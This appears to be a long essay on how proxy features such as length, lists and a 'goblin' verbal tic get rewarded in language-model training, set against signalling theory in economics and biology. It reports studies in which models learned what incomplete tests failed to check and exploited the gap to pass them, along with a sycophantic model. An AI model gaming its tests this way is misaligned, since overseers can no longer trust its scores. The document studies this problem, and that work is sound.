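This comparison removes differences between tasks, but the two sets of outputs may have differed in other ways. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. OpenAI's account does not mention a test that replaced "goblin" with an ordinary word and scored the answer again. Such a test would matter because, if the word itself raises the reward, nothing limits how often it will be used, unlike a tic that spreads only because it appears in better answers.

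Shared parameters could explain why mentions rose at nearly the same relative rate without the Nerdy instructions. If an update adds the same amount to the word's score z with and without those instructions, it multiplies the word's odds by the same factor in both conditions. A rare word's probability almost equals its odds, so its probability changes by nearly the same factor too. Another influence on both conditions could also explain the similar rise. OpenAI says only that the evidence suggests the habit transferred from the Nerdy training.

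### How reused outputs keep a habit alive

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it there. The company describes a loop that could keep such a habit going:

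1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in rollouts.
4. Developers use some of these rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers.
5. The model then produces the word more readily.

The fourth step removes the need for the original reward. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to each word of the example, regardless of why the word is there. The new model's rollouts can then become examples for a later one.

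A simple calculation shows how long copying alone could preserve a word. Suppose that a share m of the fine-tuning examples comes from the previous model and the rest from a source where the word has an ordinary frequency b. If each new model reproduces the frequency in its examples, then

new frequency = m · old frequency + (1 − m) · b

Each generation keeps a fraction m of the previous generation's excess over b. The excess halves every generation if m is 0.5, but takes almost seven generations to halve if m is 0.9. Under these assumptions, copying can make a habit last long after its reward is gone, but cannot make it more common.

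Something else must therefore have contributed to the increase in GPT-5.5. Developers might have chosen examples for their playful style and so included more that mentioned goblins. The original reward might also have contributed, since GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had identified that reward as the source. A search of the model's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

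The search confirms that the material for the loop was present, but measuring how much of the habit came from it would require training a comparable model without those examples. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Because it made both changes, a decline in the habit in later models would not show which one was responsible.

The research organisation Forethought calls this kind of inheritance "direct inertia". *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* cites experiments in which a model picked up another's attitudes from its answers, even after researchers had filtered out the examples that expressed them. It uses these to answer the objection that developers keep model-written answers because they are correct, so the answers should pass on skills rather than habits. Forethought expects narrow, noticeable habits to be fairly easy to remove with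 examples that counter them, and broad attitudes to be harder. By that estimate, the goblin habit should be fairly easy to remove.

### Models that represent the judge's criterion

A policy can learn to write lists or mention goblins without representing anything about the judge, but some recent work finds that policies also learn what the judge will accept. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models on programming problems, using a deliberately incomplete set of tests for the reward and a complete set to check whether the programs worked. The judge was a program, which shows that verifiable rewards can also favour the wrong feature if the verification is incomplete.

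In their main experiment, the pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%. On the complete tests it peaked at 49% after about 100 training steps, then fell to 12%. Before the models began to exploit the gap regularly, they became better at assessing whether a program was correct, then at predicting whether the tests would accept it, and finally at identifying what the tests failed to check. Beigi and colleagues measured these abilities by questioning the models about a fixed set of programs. The scores predicted later exploitation even when little was visible.

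The researchers also found patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to the three abilities. Removing these patterns reduced the exploitation and largely preserved programming skill, so the models were probably using the information. When the researchers switched to the complete tests as the reward, the exploitation subsided, but the models could still identify the gaps when questioned. The exploitation returned quickly when the researchers brought back the incomplete tests. As in the goblin case, something learned from a faulty reward outlasted it. The researchers had planted the faults in the tests themselves. Other language models scored the answers to the questions, and people checked a sample.

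Learning what a judge accepts is different from learning what its criteria are meant to achieve. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies judges that grade answers against a written list of criteria. The researchers sampled answers from a policy that had the criteria in its prompt, then compared the scores the policy gave those answers with and without the criteria. A small gap would mean that the policy had learned the criteria and no longer needed to see them. A panel of three stronger models gave untrained models with the criteria in their prompts 0.75 on medical questions and 0.65 on science questions. Policies trained with a weak judge never scored as high without the criteria. They could probably have met more of the criteria from the start, but the reward did not lead them to.

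### When the raters want the feature

A correlation between length and reward is not always an error. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may be more informative, in which case a reward model should score them higher. Lists can also make instructions easier to follow. If raters prefer longer answers and lists for good reason, a policy that produces them is doing what its developers intended.

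Preference data alone cannot show which correlations are errors. Lamparth and colleagues note that length can affect quality in several ways at once, so a single label of "relevant" or "spurious" does not fit it well. Fein and colleagues use a narrower standard: a judge may consider length, but length should not lead it to prefer a wrong answer to a right one. By this standard, both the older reward model that favoured wordy answers and the newer ones that marked them down were at fault.

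Optimisation can exaggerate even a reasonable preference. In the invented example, 60% of choices favoured a list, and the best policy under a weak penalty used one almost every time. Readers who disliked lists, or liked them only for some questions, would get them anyway. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that a real human preference for certain formats can still distort training, because the policy can easily earn reward by using them.

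What raters choose may also differ from what they would want on reflection. Users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o seemed to like it, but OpenAI still withdrew it. How developers ask for a judgement can also affect the answer. In one dataset where GPT-4 gave a general preference, 42.8% of the preferred answers and 16.8% of the others contained bold type. In another, where GPT-4 rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following separately, bold type appeared in 3.2% of the preferred answers and 2.6% of the others. The two datasets are not strictly comparable because the answers came from different models, but Zhang and colleagues think the separate ratings may have reduced the bias by directing attention to content.

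## The view that a signal is reliable when it is costly to fake

An employer who pays more for a degree may be rewarding something that adds nothing to the work, much as some judges reward answers for containing lists. But a degree can still distinguish good workers from poor ones, whereas lists stop distinguishing good answers once a language model puts them in every answer. In the 1970s, an economist and a biologist separately proposed why a signal like the degree might stay reliable.

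### Spence's job market

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) treats hiring as an investment under uncertainty, because an employer cannot see in advance how productive an applicant will be. In the version of Spence's example in the lecture slides *Spence's Job Market Signaling Model*, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Education of length y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2, counting time and effort as well as money, but it doesn't change what either group produces. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else.

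Studying beyond the threshold brings no extra pay, and neither does stopping short of it, so each worker chooses between no education and exactly y*. With a threshold of 1.5, workers keep these amounts after paying for their education:

| | No education | Education of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker who produces 1 | 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| Worker who produces 2 | 1 | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 |

The less productive workers do better without education and the more productive ones do better with it. The same is true whenever

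2 − y* < 1 and 2 − y*/2 > 1

which means any threshold between 1 and 2. If the threshold were 0.8, the less productive workers would study too, because they would keep 1.2, and the employer would be paying 2 to people who produce 1. If it were 2.5, nobody would study, because even the more productive workers would keep only 0.75. Between 1 and 2, every hire confirms the employer's belief about education. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable state in which different types of sender choose different signals.

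In this equilibrium, education predicts output perfectly. But if someone gave a less productive worker a free degree, that worker would still produce 1, so education is a proxy feature. Wage data alone cannot show whether real education works this way, because a degree that taught useful skills would also come with higher pay.

The lecture notes *Signaling and Screening* (2009) point out that there are infinitely many such equilibria, some much more wasteful than others. Suppose the two kinds of worker are equally common. If nobody could study, competing employers would pay everyone the average output, 1.5. With an education threshold of 1.5, the less productive workers keep 1 and the more productive ones keep 1.25 after the cost of studying, so every worker is worse off. Autor concludes more generally, in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, that the information a market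 reveals may not be worth its cost to society.

### Cost and difference in cost

Suppose instead that education costs both kinds of worker y. Anyone who meets the threshold y* keeps 2 − y*, and anyone without education keeps 1. Everyone studies if the threshold is below 1, nobody does if it is above 1, and both kinds are indifferent if it is exactly 1. No threshold gives the two kinds different reasons to study, and raising the cost equally for everyone does not change this. If education cost both kinds ten times as much, they would all give up at a threshold of 0.1 instead of 1.

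More generally, let the less productive workers pay c₁ for each unit of education and the more productive ones c₂, and let the signal raise pay by b. A threshold separates them if

b/c₁ < y* < b/c₂

Such a threshold exists only if c₁ is greater than c₂. The signal is therefore reliable because the costs differ, and a high cost that everyone shares would not make it reliable.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025) note in *Undermining Mental Proof* that if both costs fall by half, some difference between them remains and the behaviour keeps some of its power as a signal. In Spence's example, the workable thresholds would then lie between 2 and 4 instead of between 1 and 2. If an employer kept the old threshold of 1.5, everyone would meet it. The signal remains reliable after a general fall in costs only if employers can require more of it, which may be impossible with a fixed qualification.

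A signal can also separate two types of sender when it costs both the same but benefits them differently. If a signal costs everyone 1.5 and brings a benefit of 2 to one type and 1 to the other, only the first type will use it. A hungry chick, for example, may gain more from a meal than a well-fed one, so begging harder can be worthwhile for it even if begging costs both chicks the same. In general, as Wojtowicz and DeDeo put it, sending the signal must bring a net gain to one type and a net loss to the other.

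### Zahavi's handicap principle

In 1975, the biologist Amotz Zahavi tried to explain why females prefer males whose ornaments, such as the peacock's train, seem to endanger them. He treated the ornament as a test that a male passes by surviving with it, so a female who chooses him can be confident of his quality. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) traces how this explanation developed.

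An invented example shows when the test works. Half of the young males are strong and half are weak, and the ornament is equally common in both groups. They survive to adulthood at these rates:

| | Without the ornament | With the ornament |
|---|---|---|
| Strong males | 90% | 60% |
| Weak males | 50% | 10% |

Among the adults, 86% of ornamented males are strong, compared with 64% of plain ones. But if the ornament halved the survival rates of both strong and weak males, to 45% and 25%, only 64% of ornamented males would be strong, the same as for plain males. A dangerous ornament is evidence of strength only if it reduces the survival of weak males by a larger proportion than that of strong males.

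Even if an ornament indicates strength, a female who chooses an ornamented male may have fewer surviving sons, because they can inherit the ornament too. John Maynard Smith objected that it was not obvious whether the offspring's better quality would make up for the handicap. If sons in the example inherit both their father's strength and his ornament, 53% of an ornamented male's sons survive, compared with 76% of a plain male's. Richard Dawkins remarked that, by Zahavi's logic, selection should favour males with only one leg and one eye. Researchers tested Zahavi's proposal with several mathematical models, none of which supported it.

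Zahavi also argued that signals are reliable because they are wasteful, and that they evolve by a special process, "signal selection", that favours waste. The economist Thorstein Veblen had similarly argued earlier that the rich displayed their wealth by squandering it. Penn and Számadó object that buying useful things poorer people could not afford would be just as hard to imitate, and that Veblen did not explain why the rich don't do that instead.

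In a two-page letter in 1977, Zahavi proposed instead that males adjust their ornaments to their own condition, because an ornament of a given size costs a high-quality male less than a low-quality one. This is close to Spence's argument. Zahavi also noted that such a signal might be useful at very small cost.

### Grafen's conditions

Most biologists doubted the handicap principle until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that he said vindicated it. In the model, a male of quality q chooses a level of advertising a. Females cannot see his quality, so they judge it from his advertising and arrive at an assessment p. His fitness w depends on all three quantities, and the model requires that:

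- More advertising lowers his fitness if the females' assessment stays the same: ∂w/∂a < 0.
- A better assessment raises his fitness: ∂w/∂p > 0.
- Advertising is relatively cheaper for better males: the ratio (∂w/∂a) / (∂w/∂p) rises with q. The ratio is negative, so "rises" means that it gets closer to zero.

The simplest case is w = p − a/q, in which a male of quality 2 pays half as much for the same advertising as a male of quality 1. A male gains by advertising more until the improvement in his assessment no longer covers the cost, which happens when dp/da = 1/q. If the females' assessments are correct, p equals q. If the worst males have a quality of 1 and do not advertise, the solution is

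a = (q² − 1) / 2

A male of quality 2 therefore advertises at 1.5, which lowers his fitness by 0.75 to 1.25. If he imitated a male of quality 3, he would have to advertise at 4, and his fitness would fall to 1. A male of quality 1 who imitated the male of quality 2 would end with a fitness of 0.5 instead of 1. Spence's example gives the same figures with a threshold of 1.5. Penn and Számadó describe the two models as nearly identical, although Grafen thought the economic models had little to offer biologists.

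Grafen concluded that signals of quality are honest, costly, and more costly for lower-quality males. He also claimed that honesty requires waste and that any character that signals quality "must be a handicap". Maynard Smith publicly apologised to Zahavi at a meeting of the Royal Society, and Dawkins withdrew his earlier objections.

The model did not resolve Maynard Smith's original question about inheritance. In Grafen's companion paper on genetics, a male's quality came from his environment, and females benefited by having more young rather than better ones. Nöldeke and Samuelson later modelled a female's success as depending on her mate's quality minus the cost of his display. They found a signalling equilibrium only if the females did not bear that cost.

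### Honest signals that cost nothing

In Grafen's model, honest males bear a cost for their signals, but this does not show that the cost keeps them honest. Penn and Számadó cite work by Hurd in 1995, and by Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom in 2001, showing that the costs honest senders bear in equilibrium are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. The case of equal education costs shows why they are not sufficient.

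A small change to Spence's example shows that a signal can be reliable without costing honest signallers anything. Suppose the threshold is still 1.5, but the more productive workers find studying neither pleasant nor unpleasant, so it costs them nothing. The less productive workers would still incur a cost of 1.5 to gain 1 if they cheated by studying, so they do not study. The signal separates the two groups perfectly, and no one incurs a cost. If the more productive workers enjoyed studying, they would benefit from the studying itself, and the signal would be just as reliable.

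The penalty for cheating can also come from other animals. Magnus Enquist modelled contests in which strong and weak rivals choose between two signals that take no effort to produce, then decide whether to fight. Suppose that the prize is worth 2 and half of the rivals are strong. An honest weak animal retreats from strong rivals and fights weak ones, gaining an average of 0.8 per fight after injuries, or 0.4 per contest overall. A weak animal that claims to be strong takes the whole prize from weak rivals but loses 3 whenever a strong rival attacks it, for an average of −0.5. The weak animal therefore does better by signalling honestly, even though bluffing takes no more effort. But if only a fifth of the rivals were strong, the bluffer would average 1 and the honest animal 0.64, so the signal would stop being reliable.

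Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, extended the argument to signals that can vary continuously. Their senders try to obtain some amount z of a resource, such as food from a parent. B(z) is the benefit of receiving that amount, and ẑ is the amount that the receiver would do best to give a sender of quality q. The researchers looked for every function T that could be added to the benefit to make honesty the sender's best choice. When costs and benefits add up, the answer is

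T(q, z) = D(q) − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

B′ and B″ are the slope and curvature of the benefit, and ε is any positive number. The term in (z − ẑ) cancels the incentive to ask for slightly more, and the squared term makes fitness fall on either side of ẑ. D(q) is what an honest sender gains or loses by signalling, whatever the receiver does. D(q) can be negative, zero or positive, because adding the same amount to every option does not change which one is best.

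For example, suppose that a chick's benefit equals the food it gets, the parent does best to give 3, D is 0 and ε is 1. Ignoring the remaining terms, asking for 2 or 3 costs the chick nothing, while asking for 4 costs it 2. Its fitness is then 2 if it asks for 2, 3 if it asks for 3, and 2 if it asks for 4, so it asks for 3. If D were −1, each fitness would fall by 1 and the chick would still ask for 3. Someone who measured only the cost of honest requests would find 0 or 1, depending on D, and would not learn why chicks don't exaggerate.

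When benefits and costs are multiplied together, as when a display affects both survival and mating success, they are no longer independent. Számadó and colleagues found that honest signals can still be cost-free or beneficial in this case. They argue that Grafen's model produced costly signals because it also assumed that stronger signals always cost more and that the worst senders incur no cost. Under these assumptions, anyone who sends a stronger signal than the worst senders must incur some cost.

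The formula ensures that small exaggerations fail, but not that large ones do, because its remaining terms can take any values. It also allows solutions in which signal strength does not rise or fall steadily with quality, so a receiver could not infer quality from the signal. The result also does not show that evolution will reach an honest equilibrium rather than a dishonest one.

### How defenders reply

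Defenders of costly signalling theory can accept that honest signals may be free, because they can count the cost of cheating instead. Economists already apply the term "costly signalling" to any model in which signalling has a cost term. Grafen and two co-authors later argued that costly signalling theory explains why honesty evolves, while physical limits on cheating are one way it is achieved. For example, a toad's call may reveal its size because a small toad cannot produce a deep sound. Számadó and colleagues accept that such limits can keep signals honest but reject the claim that costly signalling is the general explanation.

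A longer tail usually takes more material to grow, and an animal that doesn't display uses no resources on display. Grafen's result relies on these assumptions, and Penn and Számadó concede that this part of the model may be biologically realistic. Honest signals without a cost could then be possible in theory but uncommon among tails and antlers, though we can't determine from equations how common they are.

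Some of the dispute is about what to call the theory. In 1981, Zahavi wrote that a signal is reliable only when a cheat would have to invest more than it could gain, which is very close to the critics' position. Penn and Számadó treat that statement as part of his 1977 proposal and deny that it is a version of the handicap principle. The models do not support the separate claim that signals work because they are wasteful. An animal that could send the same honest signal with less investment would do better.

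Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite observations of gazelles that leap high when wild dogs are near. The dogs were more likely to chase gazelles that leapt less often, and gazelles that leapt more intensively were more likely to escape if chased. The leaps therefore seem to carry information, but these observations don't show whether a slow gazelle avoids leaping because it would be too costly or because it can't leap well.

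Számadó and colleagues point out that chicks' begging calls cost much less than many biologists assumed, and that peacocks with longer trains take off faster. The peacock result is weaker evidence than it looks, because healthier males might grow longer trains and still take off faster despite the extra length. A better test would lengthen the trains of strong and weak males and compare how much takeoff speed each group loses. According to Penn and Számadó, very few researchers have tested Grafen's model, and most have measured the total cost of signals instead.

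### Conspicuous traits that signal nothing

A trait can also be stable and conspicuous without carrying any information. The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher suggested that if females come to prefer an ornament for any reason, their sons will tend to inherit the ornament and their daughters the preference. Each then helps the other spread, in a process called runaway selection. It ends when the danger of a larger ornament outweighs the benefit of extra matings.

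Suppose that all males are of equal quality and half of the adults have long tails. A share f of the females mate only with long-tailed males, and the rest choose at random. Long-tailed males then get 1 + f matings for every 1 − f that short-tailed males get. If 60% of long-tailed males and 90% of short-tailed ones reach adulthood, long tails spread when

0.6(1 + f) > 0.9(1 − f)

which requires f to be more than 0.2. The preference spreads too, because the offspring of choosy females tend to carry the genes for both. It needs no benefit of its own, like the verbal tic that became more common because it accompanied careful reasoning.

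Fisher also thought females might be attracted to ornaments as a rough sign of health. An ornament could therefore begin as a signal and keep growing after it had stopped being informative. Dawkins compared runaway selection to people buying books and records because they are already popular.

Alternatively, males may exploit a preference that females already have for another reason, such as a sensitivity to certain colours or sounds that helps them find food. In 1990, Alexandra Basolo reported that female platyfish preferred males to which she had attached an artificial sword, an extension of the tail fin. Male platyfish naturally lack swords, though their close relatives, the swordtails, have them. The preference may therefore be older than the ornament, but this depends on whether the ancestors of platyfish had swords and lost them.

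The accounts make different predictions:

| Account | Males with the larger trait | Females of related species that never had the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling | Are of higher quality | Need not prefer it |
| Runaway selection | Have more attractive sons, but are no healthier | Need not prefer it |
| Existing preference | Need not be of higher quality | Often prefer it |

Males with more developed ornaments often survive better, which favours signalling over a purely runaway process. Both processes could still be at work, and Penn and Számadó agree that an ornament can attract mates by fashion and also indicate good genes. A trait that began by exploiting an existing preference could later become informative if healthy males could produce it more easily, so evidence of how a trait began is not enough to establish why it persists.

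### Cheap talk and partly honest signals

Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send, whether true or false. It can still be reliable if the sender and receiver want the same thing. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) describes a sender who sees whether a coin landed heads or tails and a receiver who must guess. If both gain from a correct guess, they can settle on a code by trial and error, and either of the two possible codes would work.

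Differences in cost between the messages may affect which code the two sides choose, but not whether they are honest. If one message costs 1, the other costs 3 and the coin lands heads 90% of the time, using the less costly message for heads costs 1.2 on average, and using it for tails costs 2.8. Spence (2001), in *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets*, likewise observes that signals are not very complicated when both sides have the same incentives.

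Cheap talk fails in Spence's job market because every applicant would claim to be productive. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that when interests overlap only partly, a vague message may be credible when a precise one would not be. Suppose an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and a listener tries to guess it. The adviser always wants the guess to be 0.1 too high, so the listener cannot trust an exact figure. But the adviser can credibly say whether the number is above or below 0.3. The listener then guesses 0.65 if told "above" and 0.15 if told "below". An adviser who sees exactly 0.3 would like a guess of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so neither message is better for the adviser.

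A costly signal can also be partly honest. In the job market example, now with equal numbers of both kinds of worker, a single qualification costs the less productive workers k and the more productive ones k/2. Competing employers pay its holders their average output. If k is 0.8, the less productive workers will not all go without the qualification, because any one of them would gain by getting it. They will not all get it either, because pay would fall to 1.5, leaving them with 0.7 after the cost, less than the 1 they would earn without it. In equilibrium, a quarter of them get the qualification and its holders earn 1.8, so the less productive workers do equally well with or without it.

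| Cost to a less productive worker, k | Less productive workers who get the qualification | Holders who are more productive |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 | None | 100% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 60% |
| 0.5 or less | All | 50% |

The qualification gradually becomes less informative as cheating becomes less costly. When the probability that a holder is more productive falls to 0.5, the qualification is still costly to get but no longer informative, because half of all applicants are more productive.

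## Does a signal stay informative when a trained system can produce it cheaply?

Before language models, a long and carefully formatted answer took time and effort to write. Someone who knew the subject could usually write one more easily than someone who didn't, so length and polish were some evidence of quality. A judge that learned from human writing, or from the choices of people used to reading it, might therefore reward those features. But a model in training can easily add them to good and bad answers alike, so they may stop indicating quality.

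Evidence supports only parts of this argument. Field studies suggest that people's writing reflected their effort, and that written signals became less informative once people could use language models. Researchers have directly measured judges' preference for longer answers, but this preference need not come from experience of human effort, since longer answers can also be more informative. Applying the field studies to a model in training requires an inference, because the people in those studies decided how much effort to make, whereas a policy loses no reward for extra words unless developers subtract some.

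### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models what happens when people can change their data in response to a classifier. One of its examples is a school that selects students by the number of books in their parents' home, a number that correlates strongly with success at school. Parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

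In their game, a player called Jury publishes a classifier f, which accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each input. A player called Contestant sees the classifier and may change an input x to y at a cost c(x, y), for a payoff of

f(y) − c(x, y)

Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 to Contestant, so Contestant changes the input only if the change costs less than 2. Jury wants its decisions to be right for the original inputs.

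Suppose that each book costs 0.02, and that the best rule without gaming would accept homes with more than 100 books. If Jury publishes that rule, even a family with two books can qualify by paying 1.98 for another 99. If Jury requires 200 books instead, a family with 101 still gains by qualifying, but a family with 100 would have to pay 2 and would gain nothing. The new rule accepts exactly the right homes, although many families have to buy books they don't want. Jury has to know the price of books to set this threshold, and no threshold would work if books were free.

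A classifier that ignores gaming can do little better than guessing. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reproduces an experimental setting from Hardt and colleagues and reports a benchmark accuracy of 81% on unaltered data. Once the inputs could change, a classifier that took no account of gaming was right only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Muddled information

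In the book example, everyone pays the same price, so Jury can work out how many books each family would buy. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) considers people who differ in how easily they can game a measure. A person's natural action is what they would do without any wish to impress, and their gaming ability is how easily they can do more. As the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural actions.

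Frankel and Kartik (2020), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, use a simple version of this model, in which the observed action is

x = η + mβγ

Here η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability, β is the weight that the judge gives to x, and m is how easy the data are to manipulate. If η and γ are uncorrelated, the share of the variation in x that comes from η is

R² = σ²(η) / (σ²(η) + m²β²σ²(γ))

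where σ² is the variance. Suppose that x is the length of an essay, η is how much the writer has to say, and m and both variances are 1. The judge estimates η as β times the length plus a constant. With the best constant, the average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴.

| Weight on length, β | Variation in length that comes from η | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 80% | 0.31 |
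| 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

A weight of 1 is exactly right for unpadded essays, but once writers respond to it, the judge does no better than one that ignores length. If the judge keeps refitting the weight to new essays, it can settle at 0.68, the weight that best fits the essays written in response to it. The lowest error comes at 0.59. To stay there, the judge must deliberately give length less weight than the 0.74 that would best fit the resulting essays. A reward model that developers fit once and then freeze is in a similar position to the judge with a weight of 1, because it learned from answers produced before the policy adapted to it.

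Economists have reached a similar conclusion about contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of paying teachers a fixed salary rather than tying their pay to test scores, so that they don't neglect skills that tests measure poorly.

How much information a signal loses depends on how much gaming ability, γ, varies. If the variance of γ is zero, everyone pads by the same amount, and the judge can subtract it. Length therefore stays nearly as informative when a policy adds 100 words to every answer, until the answers reach a maximum length. It becomes less informative if the policy pads some answers more than others for reasons unrelated to their quality.

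Higher stakes do not always make a measure worse. *Stakes and Signals* uses a natural experiment in Brazil in which similar students took the same test either for school accountability, with little at stake, or for admission to leading universities. The gap between richer and poorer students was wider on the admission exam, which is consistent with richer students preparing more. Yet the admission scores were more informative about how students later did at college. Frankel and Kartik's model allows for this, because a judge who also values gaming ability may do better by giving the measure more weight. Padding, though, is less likely to help a reader than exam preparation is to help a student at college.

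### Cover letters on a freelance marketplace

On Freelancer.com, an online marketplace, workers apply for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well each addressed the particular job. Proposals that nearly copied the worker's other proposals lost the points for addressing the job.

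Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, workers spent an average of 1.47 minutes reading a job post and writing a proposal. Even this small effort was informative, because workers who spent longer tended to write higher-scoring proposals. Raising the score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the price by $25.67. Employers placed no statistically significant value on general qualities, such as clear English and a professional tone, which a worker could perfect once and reuse in every application.

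From late March 2024, an improvement of one standard deviation was worth only $14.85. Proposals written with the platform's own AI tool averaged 11.88 points, compared with 5.16 for proposals written before ChatGPT. Among proposals written with the tool, those that workers spent longer on tended to score lower.

The scores also stopped predicting good work. Among workers hired in the earlier period, each extra point was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of completing the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, the estimate was close to zero, with a standard error of 0.26 percentage points, so the smaller sample does not explain the difference. The time that workers spent on their applications still predicted good ratings nearly as well as before, but employers could no longer infer it from the proposal. The scores varied more than before, so the proposals had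 not become indistinguishable.

Galdin and Silbert also modeled the earlier market and simulated removing the written signal from it. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) uses 5.8 million applications on the same platform to study the launch of its writing tool in April 2023. Only workers with certain paid memberships could use the tool, and employers could not see who had used it. The paper measures tailoring by how closely the keywords in a cover letter match those in the job post. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and by more for workers whose earlier letters were less tailored. Wojtowicz and DeDeo predict that a signal will stop being informative if AI lets people who once found it hard to send do so as easily as everyone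 else.

After the tool launched, the correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 51.8%, including for letters written without the tool. The correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%, which could make it harder for newcomers to find work. The same worker tended to have a higher chance of a job offer when they spent longer revising the tool's drafts, so editing may still have been worthwhile.

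The evidence that the tool improved tailoring is stronger than the evidence that it lowered the correlation. The researchers could measure the effect on tailoring by comparing workers with and without access. But employers' loss of trust could affect every letter, so they measured the change in the correlation by comparing the periods before and after the tool's launch. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month before the launch, which could also have contributed to the fall. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the first five months. Both studies use the same marketplace, so they do not show how employers elsewhere responded.

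### Complex writing in scientific papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found a related change in academic writing. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers released before formal publication) from three archives and estimated from the words in each abstract whether a language model had helped write it. They measured complexity by sentence length and syllables per word, and treated publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a sign of quality.

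Among preprints since 2023, more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication for papers with no sign of AI assistance, but a lower chance for papers with signs of it. The pattern appeared in all three archives and in the reviewers' scores for all 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference.

The theory of costly signals explains why complexity might become uninformative, but not why its relationship with quality should reverse. The reversal may arise because the detection method selects careless authors. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the method almost certainly misses people who edit a model's text heavily. In the papers it identifies, complexity may partly reflect how much unedited text the author left in. The researchers also say they have not established cause and effect. Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality,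 partly because the writing itself may influence reviewers.

Authors who adopted language models also produced 36% to 60% more papers than similar authors who did not, depending on the archive. Reviewers therefore have more papers to assess while one of their rough guides to quality is becoming less reliable.

### Charging for every word

The employers on Freelancer.com began to rely less on tailoring within a month of the tool's launch. A reward model's scores stay the same until developers retrain it, so developers might instead try to make the signal costly again by subtracting a charge for each word. If c is the charge per unit of length, the observed length in Frankel and Kartik's model becomes

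x = η + m(β − c)γ

A penalty of c per unit of length has the same effect on behaviour as reducing the judge's weight on length from β to β − c. If c equals β, the policy gains nothing by padding, so length returns to its natural level and is as informative as it was before anyone rewarded it. If developers then reduce the penalty below β, padding becomes worthwhile again.

An equal penalty accomplishes even less for a feature with no natural connection to quality. Suppose a judge gives 1 extra point for a list. If the penalty for a list is 0.5 points, a policy gains by adding one to every answer, and if it is 1.5 points, the policy gains by leaving lists out. The penalty changes how common lists are, but it doesn't make them more common in good answers than in bad ones. Education likewise fails to distinguish the two kinds of worker in Spence's job market model when it costs both the same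 amount.

A length penalty may still be useful if developers simply want shorter answers. If the penalty is too large, it will discourage useful explanations as well as padding.

### Charges that fall more heavily on bad answers

A penalty makes a feature informative only if it lowers the scores of bad answers more than those of good ones. Developers could penalize errors instead of words. For example, a judge could give 1 point for each factual claim but deduct 3 points if the claim is false. On a topic the policy knows well, 10% of its claims are false, so an extra claim earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 points on average. On a topic it knows poorly, half are false, so an extra claim loses 0.5 points on average. The policy then gains from adding claims only when it is well informed, so a detailed answer becomes a sign of reliability.

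In this example, any deduction between 2 and 10 points would work. With a smaller deduction, extra claims would raise the average reward on both topics, and with a larger one they would raise it on neither. The judge could check only one claim in ten, chosen at random, and deduct 30 points for an error. The average effect would be the same, but the rewards would vary more.

The judge must be able to recognise false claims, and the policy must be able to distinguish topics it can answer accurately from those it can't. A policy could also fill its answers on any topic with obvious truths, so the judge would have to score claims by how informative they are, which is harder than counting them.

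Another approach is to judge answers by features that are hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues, who tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, point out that a spammer who removes a link to malicious software defeats the purpose of the message. Developers can also penalize unnecessary steps, such as extra calls to a search tool, if they can identify them.

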